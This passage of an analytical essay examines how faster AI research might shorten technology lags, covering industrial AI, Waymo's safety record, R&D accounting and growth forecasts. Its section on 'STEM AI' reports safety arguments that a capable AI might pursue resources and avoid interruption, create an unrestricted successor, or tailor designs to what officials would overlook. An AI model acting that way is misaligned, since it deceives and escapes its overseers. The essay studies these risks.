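$$\text{measured growth}-\text{true growth}=s\,g_N-\frac{I}{Y}\,(g_I-g_Q)$$

Here $I$ is yearly investment in routines, $Y$ is the output that statisticians count, and $Q$ is total output, which combines the two. $N$ is the accumulated stock of routines, $s$ is the share of total output it accounts for, and each $g$ is a growth rate. At first, investment grows quickly while the stock is small, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock is still growing, so measured growth is too high.

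The dip in this account is partly an illusion, but firms can also suffer real losses while they reorganize. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for both effects in American factories that used AI for tasks such as checking quality with cameras. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before chatbots like ChatGPT were released.

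In 2021, plants that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for differences in equipment, management and other digital tools. Among firms followed from 2012 to 2017, the loss was about 2%.

A third method gave a loss of about 44%, but this applies only to the roughly 3% of plants in the sample that adopted AI because their managers saw no lack of AI expertise. The estimate is also fragile. Managers who saw no lack of expertise used only about 8% more AI, so the method multiplies the productivity gap between the two groups of plants by about twelve, including any part of the gap that has nothing to do with AI.

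Some of the losses do seem to be real disruption. Plants that adopted more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Plants at least 25 years old also dropped useful management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers. McElheran and colleagues compare a 32% TFP loss from dropping these practices with a total loss of 68% at the older plants, and attribute about half of the total to the dropped practices. Because the effects multiply, it is better to compare logarithms, as with solar panels, which puts the share at about 35%. Both shares rely on the fragile method, so neither is precise. Still, managers who knew which practices to keep could probably have avoided some of the loss.

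Growth came later for firms that survived from 2017 to 2021. Among them, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. At younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity. These figures exclude firms that failed, so the average gain may have been smaller.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The earlier paper lists the obstacles that plant managers named.

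| Obstacle to using AI | Share of managers | Likely kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 43% | Mixed |
| No clear use for it | 28% | Informational, if a use existed |
| Too little AI expertise at the plant | 12% | Social (skills), partly informational |
| Employees' attitudes | 9% | Social (reluctance) |
| Uncertainty about regulations or standards | 1% | Social (rules) |

Few managers cited reluctance or rules as a barrier to using AI, though they may not have noticed their own reluctance. More than a quarter couldn't identify a use for AI, just as people struggled to find uses for the early laser. Some of these managers may have been right that their plant had no use for it.

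In the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that reorganizing work around AI will take decades and has barely begun. He points out that electric utilities did not work out how to rearrange factories, and he expects that AI's users will likewise have to work out for themselves how to reorganize. His claim that the new factory layout took 40 years to develop is too strong, since engineers had published most of the case for it by 1901 and much of the later delay had other causes.

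Narayanan also suggests that people who are slow to use AI may know something about its limits. An AI agent that completes 70% of tasks could succeed on the same 70% every time, or fail unpredictably on any task. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but would have to check everything the second one did. His team found that over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If a company is holding back because AI is unreliable, better engineering would help more than trying to persuade it to adopt AI.

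### What it takes to trust a driverless car

Driverless cars have needed both better engineering and public trust. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Most of those 11 years probably went into making the cars work. Since then, Waymo has also had to show that they are safe.

Evidence from city streets strongly suggests that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower. The estimate for human drivers is adjusted for crashes not reported to the police.

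Waymo has an interest in this result, but an independent study by IIHS, which insurers fund, found something similar. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Crashes of the second kind were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

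Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles there, and freeways are the subject of California's dispute with the company. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5, 2026. Another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety."

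Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also paused freeway driving in other states. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

More engineering could remove part of this delay. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that one recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned manual traffic control, where a person directs the cars. Recognizing a closed lane is mostly a technical problem, but understanding what a police officer wants drivers to do also takes some knowledge of people.

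Even if Waymo had perfect software tomorrow, the DMV would still need evidence that it worked. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The DMV has reason to want proof, because Waymo had already taken corrective measures after similar incidents on May 18.

Suppose the cars had been entering closures about once a month. Even if a new fix did nothing, they would have a 5% chance of going three months without an incident. It would therefore take at least about three months without an incident to be 95% confident that the fix had helped. The ban prevents Waymo from collecting this evidence on California freeways, so it would have to rely on simulations, closed tracks or driving elsewhere. Better simulations could shorten the wait, but only if the DMV trusted them.

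It takes more driving to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers when the crashes being compared are rarer. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet with none after 800,000 miles is very probably safer. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to justify the same confidence. That would take about a year and a half at four million miles a week. A fleet ten times as large would need less than two months, but regulators would have to allow the larger fleet before they had the evidence. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

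Frequent improvements make a safety record harder to interpret. Waymo combines miles from different versions of its software and hardware, so part of its record describes cars that have since changed. Combining the miles is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last. But if engineers completely redesigned the software every month, a regulator would know less about the cars now on the road.

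The public also needs data that outsiders can check. According to IIHS, companies must report crashes but not how many miles they drive, and only Waymo, of the companies it studied, volunteered its mileage. IIHS researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports before they could compare the cars with human drivers. Requiring companies to report their mileage would fix much of this problem without new technology.

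### Why training takes calendar time

Training can delay a technology even when teachers know what to teach. Learners need practice, and some skills can be practiced only during occasional events. If a machine breaks down once a month, an apprentice who needs to repair ten breakdowns will take ten months on that machine. A simulator could shorten the wait by producing breakdowns on demand, but the apprentice would still need time to practice.

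The number of teachers is another limit. If each skilled worker trains $k$ apprentices at a time and training takes $T$ years, the time needed to multiply the workforce by $M$ is

$$t=T\,\frac{\ln M}{\ln(1+k)}$$

This ignores retirement and assumes that every apprentice becomes a teacher. Suppose an industry has 1,000 technicians and needs 16,000.

| Training time | Apprentices per technician | Years to reach 16,000 |
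|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 | 16 |
| 4 years | 3 | 8 |
| 1 year | 1 | 4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 2 |

Early cotton mills were held back by a shortage of skilled workers. Juhász and colleagues cite a historian's claim that only a handful of British millwrights knew how to build the gearing for a new mill. Britain also restricted the emigration of skilled workers. When English engineers came to Toulouse anyway to build a mill, other local owners hired several of them as soon as they had finished. A perfect manual would have helped these owners, but they would still have needed people who could cut gears and align shafts.

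Engineers can avoid some of this delay by designing machines that need less skill. In the example with one apprentice per technician, cutting training from four years to one saves 12 years, more than most improvements in teaching could save. A new machine causes less trouble if it fits the way people already work. The Fourdrinier machine mechanized the forming of paper, and French owners could usually install it by rebuilding two sections of an existing mill. Workers had to learn to use it, but surviving records contain few reports of conflicts or management problems. Output per worker rose less in paper than in cotton, so a machine that fits in easily may also bring smaller gains. This is not always true, since metalworks nearly doubled their output per worker without reorganizing.

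Driverless cars take simplification further, because passengers don't need driving lessons. Waymo still needs some skilled people, since its cars can request help from remote staff in unusual situations. But one person can help many cars, so Waymo can train far fewer people than a taxi firm that needs a driver for every car.

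## How much of the total delay disappears when knowledge arrives sooner

Faster research shortens only the part of a lag that people spend finding things out. If each step starts when the previous one ends, the new lag is

$$T'=\frac{K}{s}+P$$

where $K$ is the number of years of knowledge work, $s$ is how many times faster that work becomes, and $P$ is the number of years that everything else takes. (Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to predict how much faster a program will run if only part of it speeds up.)

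If a technology has a 40-year lag that includes 15 years of knowledge work, tenfold faster research cuts those 15 years to 1.5 and the total lag to 26.5. Instant research would still leave a lag of 25 years. The first increases in research speed save the most time. Doubling the speed saves 7.5 years, half of the possible total, while going from tenfold to instant saves only another 1.5.

The formula gives very different results for the cases in earlier sections. The second column of figures in the table shows how much time full knowledge at the start would have saved.

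| Case | Lag (years) | Due to missing knowledge (years) | Lag with tenfold faster research (years) | Share removed by instant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric drive in American factories, 1885 to 1919 | 34 | 7 to 20 | 16 to 28 | 20% to 60% |
| Penicillin, 1928 to 1944 | 15.5 | About 12 | About 5 | Nearly 80% |
| Solar panels at about \$1 a watt, 1980 to 2012 | 32 | About 20 | About 14 | About 60% |
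| Rentosertib, if approved in 2031 | 11 to 12 | 1.5 | About 10 | About 13% |

Rentosertib's share is low partly because AI had already shortened its discovery, and partly because the table counts its trials in $P$, although their purpose is to produce knowledge. If a model could replace those trials, most of the lag would move into $K$.

The penicillin figure is probably too optimistic. If the seven years in which almost nobody worked on the drug had still passed, the lag would have fallen only to about 11 years. But people might not have left penicillin alone for so long if testing the idea had taken a few weeks.

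### Research that overlaps with other work

The formula also overstates the saving when research and physical work overlap. In the 40-year example, researchers might do five years of work before anyone builds anything, and the other ten while builders put up factories and power lines. The physical and social steps then take 35 years, so instant knowledge would cut the lag to 35 years rather than the 25 the formula gives.

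Those ten years of research are not on the critical path, so speeding them up may save money or improve the product but doesn't make the project finish sooner.

The critical path can also change when one step gets faster. A new kind of power plant might need 12 years of research on materials and 10 years of construction, with both starting together. It would open after 12 years. If only research takes half as long, the plant opens just two years earlier, because construction now finishes last. If only construction takes half as long, the plant opens no earlier. If both take half as long, it opens six years earlier. The value of faster research therefore depends on whether other work speeds up too.

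Companies that already overlap their steps have less to gain from faster research. Moderna arranged to manufacture its vaccine before the first trial had produced results, so some of the factory work no longer added to the delay. The trials then made up an even larger share of the remaining wait.

### Arriving before or after a building boom

A small change in when a design arrives can make a large difference to when people use it, because some industries build most of their plants in waves. If an industry builds plants that last 30 years in 2000 and replaces them in 2030, a design that is ready in 1999 goes into use in 2000, while one that is ready in 2001 waits until 2030. Having the design ready in 1999 instead of 2001 therefore brings its use forward by 30 years, but having it ready in 2001 instead of 2004 saves no time because it would still wait until 2030.

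These differences even out over many designs. If designs are equally likely to arrive at any point in the 30-year cycle, and faster research delivers each one three years sooner, a tenth of them move into an earlier wave. Those designs save 30 years each and the rest save nothing, so the average saving across an economy is still three years.

Something like this happened in American factories, where manufacturers added a great deal of capital between 1909 and 1919 but very little in the next decade. A toolmaker who knew by 1908 how to build motors into ordinary lathes could have sold such lathes to owners who were buying new equipment anyway. By 1920, the toolmaker would more often have had to persuade owners to replace lathes that still worked.

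The wait is sometimes shorter. A much better design can justify scrapping nearly new plants, and owners can sometimes add an improvement to an existing plant. Where owners replace a little equipment every year, as the turnover formula assumes, they can start adopting a new design without waiting for the next wave of replacements.

### From one technology to many

Across a whole economy, a shorter lag gives a one-time gain unless inventions also come faster. Suppose one new technology appears every year, each with a 40-year lag that starts with 15 years of knowledge work. If research then becomes ten times faster, technologies already past the knowledge stage still need up to 25 years, so they keep arriving at one a year for the next 25 years. The 15 technologies that were in the knowledge stage when research sped up then arrive within 18 months, after which the rate returns to one a year.

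In practice, the gains would start sooner than in this example, because software and other products that need little construction have much shorter lags. The many new technologies might then arrive more slowly than the example assumes, because they would compete for the same builders and electricians. But the example still shows why a faster flow of inventions matters more for long-run growth than a single reduction in the lag.

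### How much growth has come from research

Another way to estimate the effect of faster research is to measure how much growth research has produced so far. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) did this for the United States in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Total factor productivity accounted for 0.8 points of that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to private research and development (R&D), and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D added about the same. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 points, roughly a fifth of labor productivity growth.

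About half of the growth came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment). Much of the rest came from better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work rather than research. A 1% increase in labor raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is about five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

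They still concede that a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Three extra points would more than double the growth of labor productivity, from 1.9% to 4.9% a year. By their figures, 1% more R&D raises output by about 0.12%, so three extra points would require research effort to grow 25 percentage points faster every year (3/0.12). No country could train human researchers that quickly, but the number of AI researchers can grow as fast as the supply of computers allows.

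This accounting probably understates research's contribution. It counts a new lathe with its own motor mainly as capital, although nobody could have bought one before engineers knew how to build it. In the standard growth model, higher total factor productivity makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it per worker. With labor's weight at 0.6, each point of growth in total factor productivity from research eventually adds 1/0.6, or about 1.7, points to growth in output per hour. R&D's contribution then rises from 0.4 points to 0.67, or 35% of the total. If R&D were responsible for all growth in total factor productivity, its share would be 70%.

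Low spending on R&D does not prove that R&D is worth little, either. A company that invents something often captures only a small part of the benefit, because others copy it. On the other hand, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if R&D caused all productivity growth, the estimates in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) would imply that 1% more R&D raises output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labor. This weakens the claim that research is the best use of AI. But it also means research effort would have to grow only 10 percentage points faster, instead of 25, to add three points to growth.

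Output also leaves out much of what people want from research. A drug that gives retired people ten more healthy years might add little to output per hour. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that better health could matter more for well-being than AI's effect on growth.

Erdil and Barnett's accounting is useful as a warning that research laboratories produce only some of the knowledge that growth depends on. Learning by doing, better management and the spread of known methods also supply missing knowledge, but none of them counts as R&D. The accounting therefore does not measure how much of past delays came from missing knowledge.

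Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could speed up all of research. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing articles and grant applications. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The list does not show how long each task takes, but if all 14 took equal time and AI did the six ten times faster, 15 years of research would still take about nine. Their judgments were about the AI of early 2025, and they counted planning a study among the tasks that need more than reasoning. Handling tissue samples is a more lasting obstacle for an AI without robots.

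### Weak links

Erdil and Barnett's accounting covers past growth, when no part of the economy improved nearly as fast as AI might now improve research. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that even enormous progress in some tasks raises total output only modestly if the other tasks, which he calls weak links, do not improve.

History gives some support to this idea. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Many of those inventions also made research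 more productive. They may have kept growth from slowing, but they did not speed it up for long.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the largest possible gain. If some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $c$ is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential.

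Jones and Tonetti apply this to all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, making that work infinitely productive multiplies output by $1.5^{0.43}$, an increase of about 19%. The gain is limited because output still depends on construction, nursing and all the other work that can't be done remotely.

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the economy's gain is $1/(1-c)$, the same formula that gives the speedup for a project whose steps follow one another. In the 40-year example, knowledge work takes 15/40 of the time, so making it instant speeds up the whole project by a factor of $1/(1-15/40) = 40/25$, or 1.6. Jones and Tonetti's preferred value for $\sigma$ is 0.3, which makes weak links even more of an obstacle.

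The result is very sensitive to $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the gain from automating all computer work is 50% instead of 19%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The same economy may have a higher $\sigma$ over decades than over a few years, because people have time to redesign products and workplaces so they need less of whatever is scarce.

The 19% also excludes what the replaced workers would produce in their next jobs. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, and were as productive there as the people and machines already doing them, those tasks would get 50% more labor and equipment. Output would then rise by 79% (1.5 × 1.19). That is an upper limit, since a retrained accountant would not immediately be a good electrician, and there might not be enough tools for everyone. But it suggests that much of the gain would come from workers moving to other tasks, which is slower.

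Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth might change as AI automates both production and research. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only once machines can do the last tasks, around 2060. In both cases, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation.

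These dates depend on measurements that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic." They asked ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated over the years. Based on its answers, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulation uses the 3.6-point figure to project how fast machines will improve.

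Critics disagree mainly about how soon the weak links will disappear. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to the weight economists put on such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Neither forecast tests the idea of weak links, because an economy can have severe bottlenecks for years and then grow very fast once machines remove them.

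### Whether ideas or their use have slowed

If we want faster research to raise growth, it helps to know why growth has been slow while research spending has risen. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and coauthors, gives one answer: research productivity has fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and the paper found similar declines in productivity in other industries.

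If they are right, $K$ grows over time, and some of AI's speedup will only keep progress from slowing. An 18-fold rise over about 40 years means the number of chip researchers had to grow by about 7% a year. A single tenfold increase in research capacity would cover about 33 years of that growth. That would help greatly, but progress would not stay faster unless capacity kept rising.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on American firms' patents and reaches a different answer. It finds that patents per unit of research have risen. Firms whose patents grow faster also tend to raise their labor productivity faster, and this link has been fairly steady. But firms' average growth, after accounting for their patents, has declined.

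So neither finding ideas nor using them inside the firm seems to have become harder, but something has slowed firms in general. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests three possible causes, none of which Fort and colleagues tested. Ideas may spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest. The workforce grows more slowly, which reduces the number of new firms. Large companies may use regulation and political connections to hold off competitors. Better research would do little about the last two.

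However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. If firms increasingly split one idea into several patents, research would look more productive and growth would look weak for the number of patents, which resembles what Fort and colleagues found. An earlier version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. That makes splitting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because patent quality is also hard to measure.

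Even if their result is correct, AI research could still help firms grow. The steady link between patents and growth suggests that a firm with twice as many good ideas would benefit about as much as it would have in 1980. But the general drag on firms would remain, so the economy would gain less than the number of new ideas alone would imply.

### Decades of diffusion or a compressed century

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. They expect the whole process to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because people and organizations change slowly.

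A technology can be widely available before people use it much. In August 2024, for example, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they describe only the early stage of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect some knowledge to arrive slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas driverless cars took more than two decades of trials on real roads. Developers could not run a million times as many trials, because mistakes would have killed people. Society also limits experiments on patients and with economic policy. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital.

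Electrification, the precedent offered for this argument, fits it only partly, because missing knowledge caused some of the delay. Air traffic control, an example from a later guide published by AI as Normal Technology, fits better. It still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows that better systems exist and that the old ones are costly.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster change in medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run experiments through robots or human assistants.

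Amodei does not assume that intelligence can do everything at once. He lists five things that limit it:

- The outside world has its own speed, since cells grow and machines run only so fast.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists wait for results from accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behavior of governments.
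- Physical laws set limits that no technology can break.

He bases the tenfold estimate on how biology has progressed. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some of the discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

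CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because biologists spent much of that time finding out what it did in bacteria. Amodei also chose famous successes, which can make discovery look easier to speed up than it is. Still, many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once.

Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because some experiments have to follow one another. If each experiment takes three months and depends on the result of the last, a year allows four rounds and ten years allow 40, however many laboratories there are. More laboratories can test more possibilities in each round, and a better researcher may need fewer rounds. Amodei is therefore open to 1,000 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years' worth in a single year.

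Clinical trials are the hardest part of Amodei's forecast to defend. He argues that they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. Larger effects allow much smaller trials, but a drug for a disease that progresses slowly would still need years of follow-up, even if its effect were as large as that of the COVID-19 vaccines, his main example.

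The two forecasts seem to conflict partly because they cover different subjects. Amodei is mainly predicting discoveries and treatments in medicine, where he thinks people readily adopt what works. He is less confident about economic growth because it depends more on human constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting change across the economy. Laboratories could make discoveries ten times faster while most workplaces still took decades to reorganize.

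Their main disagreement is over whether the limits outside AI will stay in place as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving an AI system's design cannot remove limits outside the system. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) repeats that people and organizations will set the pace, and contrasts this with predictions of a compressed century. But in a 2026 talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan allowed that the framework might stop applying after a discontinuity such as AI that improves itself. He conceded more than the 2025 guide, which held that self-improvement would not overcome the outside limits.

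Amodei thinks that intelligence will increasingly find ways around the other limits, even if it never removes them completely. For example, AI might develop cell models that replace animal experiments, or help to reform the clinical trial system. In the delay formula, Narayanan and Kapoor expect $P$ to stay roughly the same while $s$ rises, whereas Amodei expects $P$ to shrink too. Even with tenfold faster research, cutting the 40-year lag to five years would require the other 25 years to shrink to 3.5, about a seventh of their length.

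Finding a way around a limit also takes time. Amodei suggests that treating aging may depend most on a reliable early sign of how fast a person is aging, so that trials don't have to last decades. An AI might propose such a sign within days, but researchers would need years to confirm it, as with an early sign of dementia, and regulators would have to accept the evidence before any trial became shorter. Five to ten years therefore seems plausible for diseases whose treatments show effects within months, but too short for diseases that develop over decades.

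## What an AI confined to science and engineering could and could not supply

Amodei's forecast assumes an AI that could help reform clinical trials as well as design drugs. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a much narrower system, which Hubinger (2020) calls STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a model computes internally, to check that it was not considering anything outside this "sandbox."

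### Why someone might want an AI that doesn't understand people

A model that knew a lot of chemistry and no psychology would find it much harder to trick the chemists who used it. Hubinger doubts that this alone would make it safe. A very capable STEM AI might still develop goals that conflict with people's, because having more computers and fewer interruptions helps with almost any problem. It might also create a second AI that did consider things outside the sandbox. Hopefully, developers could check for such problems more easily in a model that knew nothing about people.

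*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a fuller argument, using the example of a city that wants an AI to design its transit system. Officials first test the AI on data from imaginary cities, and the designs look good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have produced designs that only look good to the officials. An AI without that knowledge can still design a bad system, but it can't tailor the design to what the officials would overlook.

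In a hypothetical case, half of an AI's designs are good, and officials approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI knows how to make bad designs look convincing, so that officials approve 60% of those, the chance falls to 60%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so the teacher learns less from the student's score.

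They also worry about mistakes in building the AI. A programming error could make it pursue the opposite of its goal, which would probably be less terrible if the goal concerned puzzles rather than human welfare. A system that understands people well is also close to being able to manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't treat these arguments as decisive, and they describe several difficulties. Such an AI is hard to use well, because people explaining what they want usually rely on the listener's understanding of people. Even technical tasks reveal something about whoever set them. For example, an engineer can hardly describe the task of designing a transit system without saying when and where people travel.

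### What general AI models achieved in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper in English. In September, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) had reported that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a task people had expected to take years.

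Most technical work also involves choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The expert or model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent then wrote the code, ran it and reported the result, and this agent was the same for every participant. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

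The score compares how much computing two attempts needed to reach the same result. If the best expert's attempt needed 20 hours and the model's needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost \$282, compared with \$9,123 for an expert's.

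Needing fewer experiments saves time even if no experiment runs faster. In the earlier example of a 40-year lag with 15 years of knowledge work, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient would cut the 15 years to 6.5. That saves 8.5 years, more than half of the 15 that instant research would save.

The figure may not apply to a chemistry laboratory or a factory. A computer could usually score each TasteVal result in under ten minutes, and the scores were precise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. One of the leading models, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated experiments to check its results. That mistake would waste more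 time where each experiment takes months.

The models also relied on known ideas. No component in 540 of their final submissions was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this may reflect the problems and the 40-hour limit as much as the models.

TasteVal does not test the ability to choose which problems to work on. Anthropic's TASTE tests part of that skill by having a model pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that experienced researchers agree on 77% of the pairs. An earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgment on 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

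### Why these results may not apply to a restricted AI

Although Claude's results show what AI can do, they don't show what a STEM AI could do, because Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 read its instructions and described its experiments in English. The experiments' subjects included modeling human preferences and choosing text for training language models, and a STEM AI should be very bad at both. Using a general model only for technical work would not answer the objection, because the model would still have knowledge about people, which Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

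Older, specialized systems are the nearest thing to a test of a restricted AI. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) notes that many of AI's discoveries up to then came from systems that cannot use human language. Most of those systems solved very difficult but well-understood mathematical problems, sometimes using large amounts of experimental data. So an AI with no knowledge of people can make discoveries, at least after people have stated the problem precisely and collected the measurements.

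A developer could try to build a broader AI by training it on scientific papers. But scientists write papers to inform and persuade other people, so each one would also teach the AI a little about scientists. Even the library of mathematics on which the Riemann proof depends reflects human choices about which theorems are interesting. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people. But it would have to rediscover a great deal that is already in textbooks, and it is unclear how capable it would be.

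The objection is weakest in mathematics, where a problem can be stated without mentioning people. In engineering and medicine, the restricted AI would depend much more on people to decide what to ask and which facts to include. The 2026 results therefore probably overstate its abilities, by an amount nobody has measured.

### Why it is easier to speed up mathematics than medicine

Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. In one set of checks, all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the afternoon of the release, and an independently written checker then went through the full proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

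Faster thinking speeds up research substantially only when ideas can be tested quickly. Suppose a researcher needs 30 days to work out each new attempt. If a computer can test it in one day, each round takes 31 days, and an AI that thinks ten times faster cuts this to four. If the test is a trial that takes 330 days, the same AI cuts each round from 360 days to 333, a saving of less than 8%. Rentosertib's trials are slow because the testing itself takes time, and automated laboratories help mainly by running many tests at once.

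In mathematics, an AI can also discard a million faulty proofs without hurting anyone or using up any material, whereas a failed drug candidate may have taken years of work and exposed hundreds of patients to side effects.

Physical research also needs a lot of preparation that has nothing to do with ideas. According to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a speed-up that people had credited to AI came from an animal facility, protocols approved in advance, veterinarians on standby and laboratory procedures that staff had redesigned to run faster.

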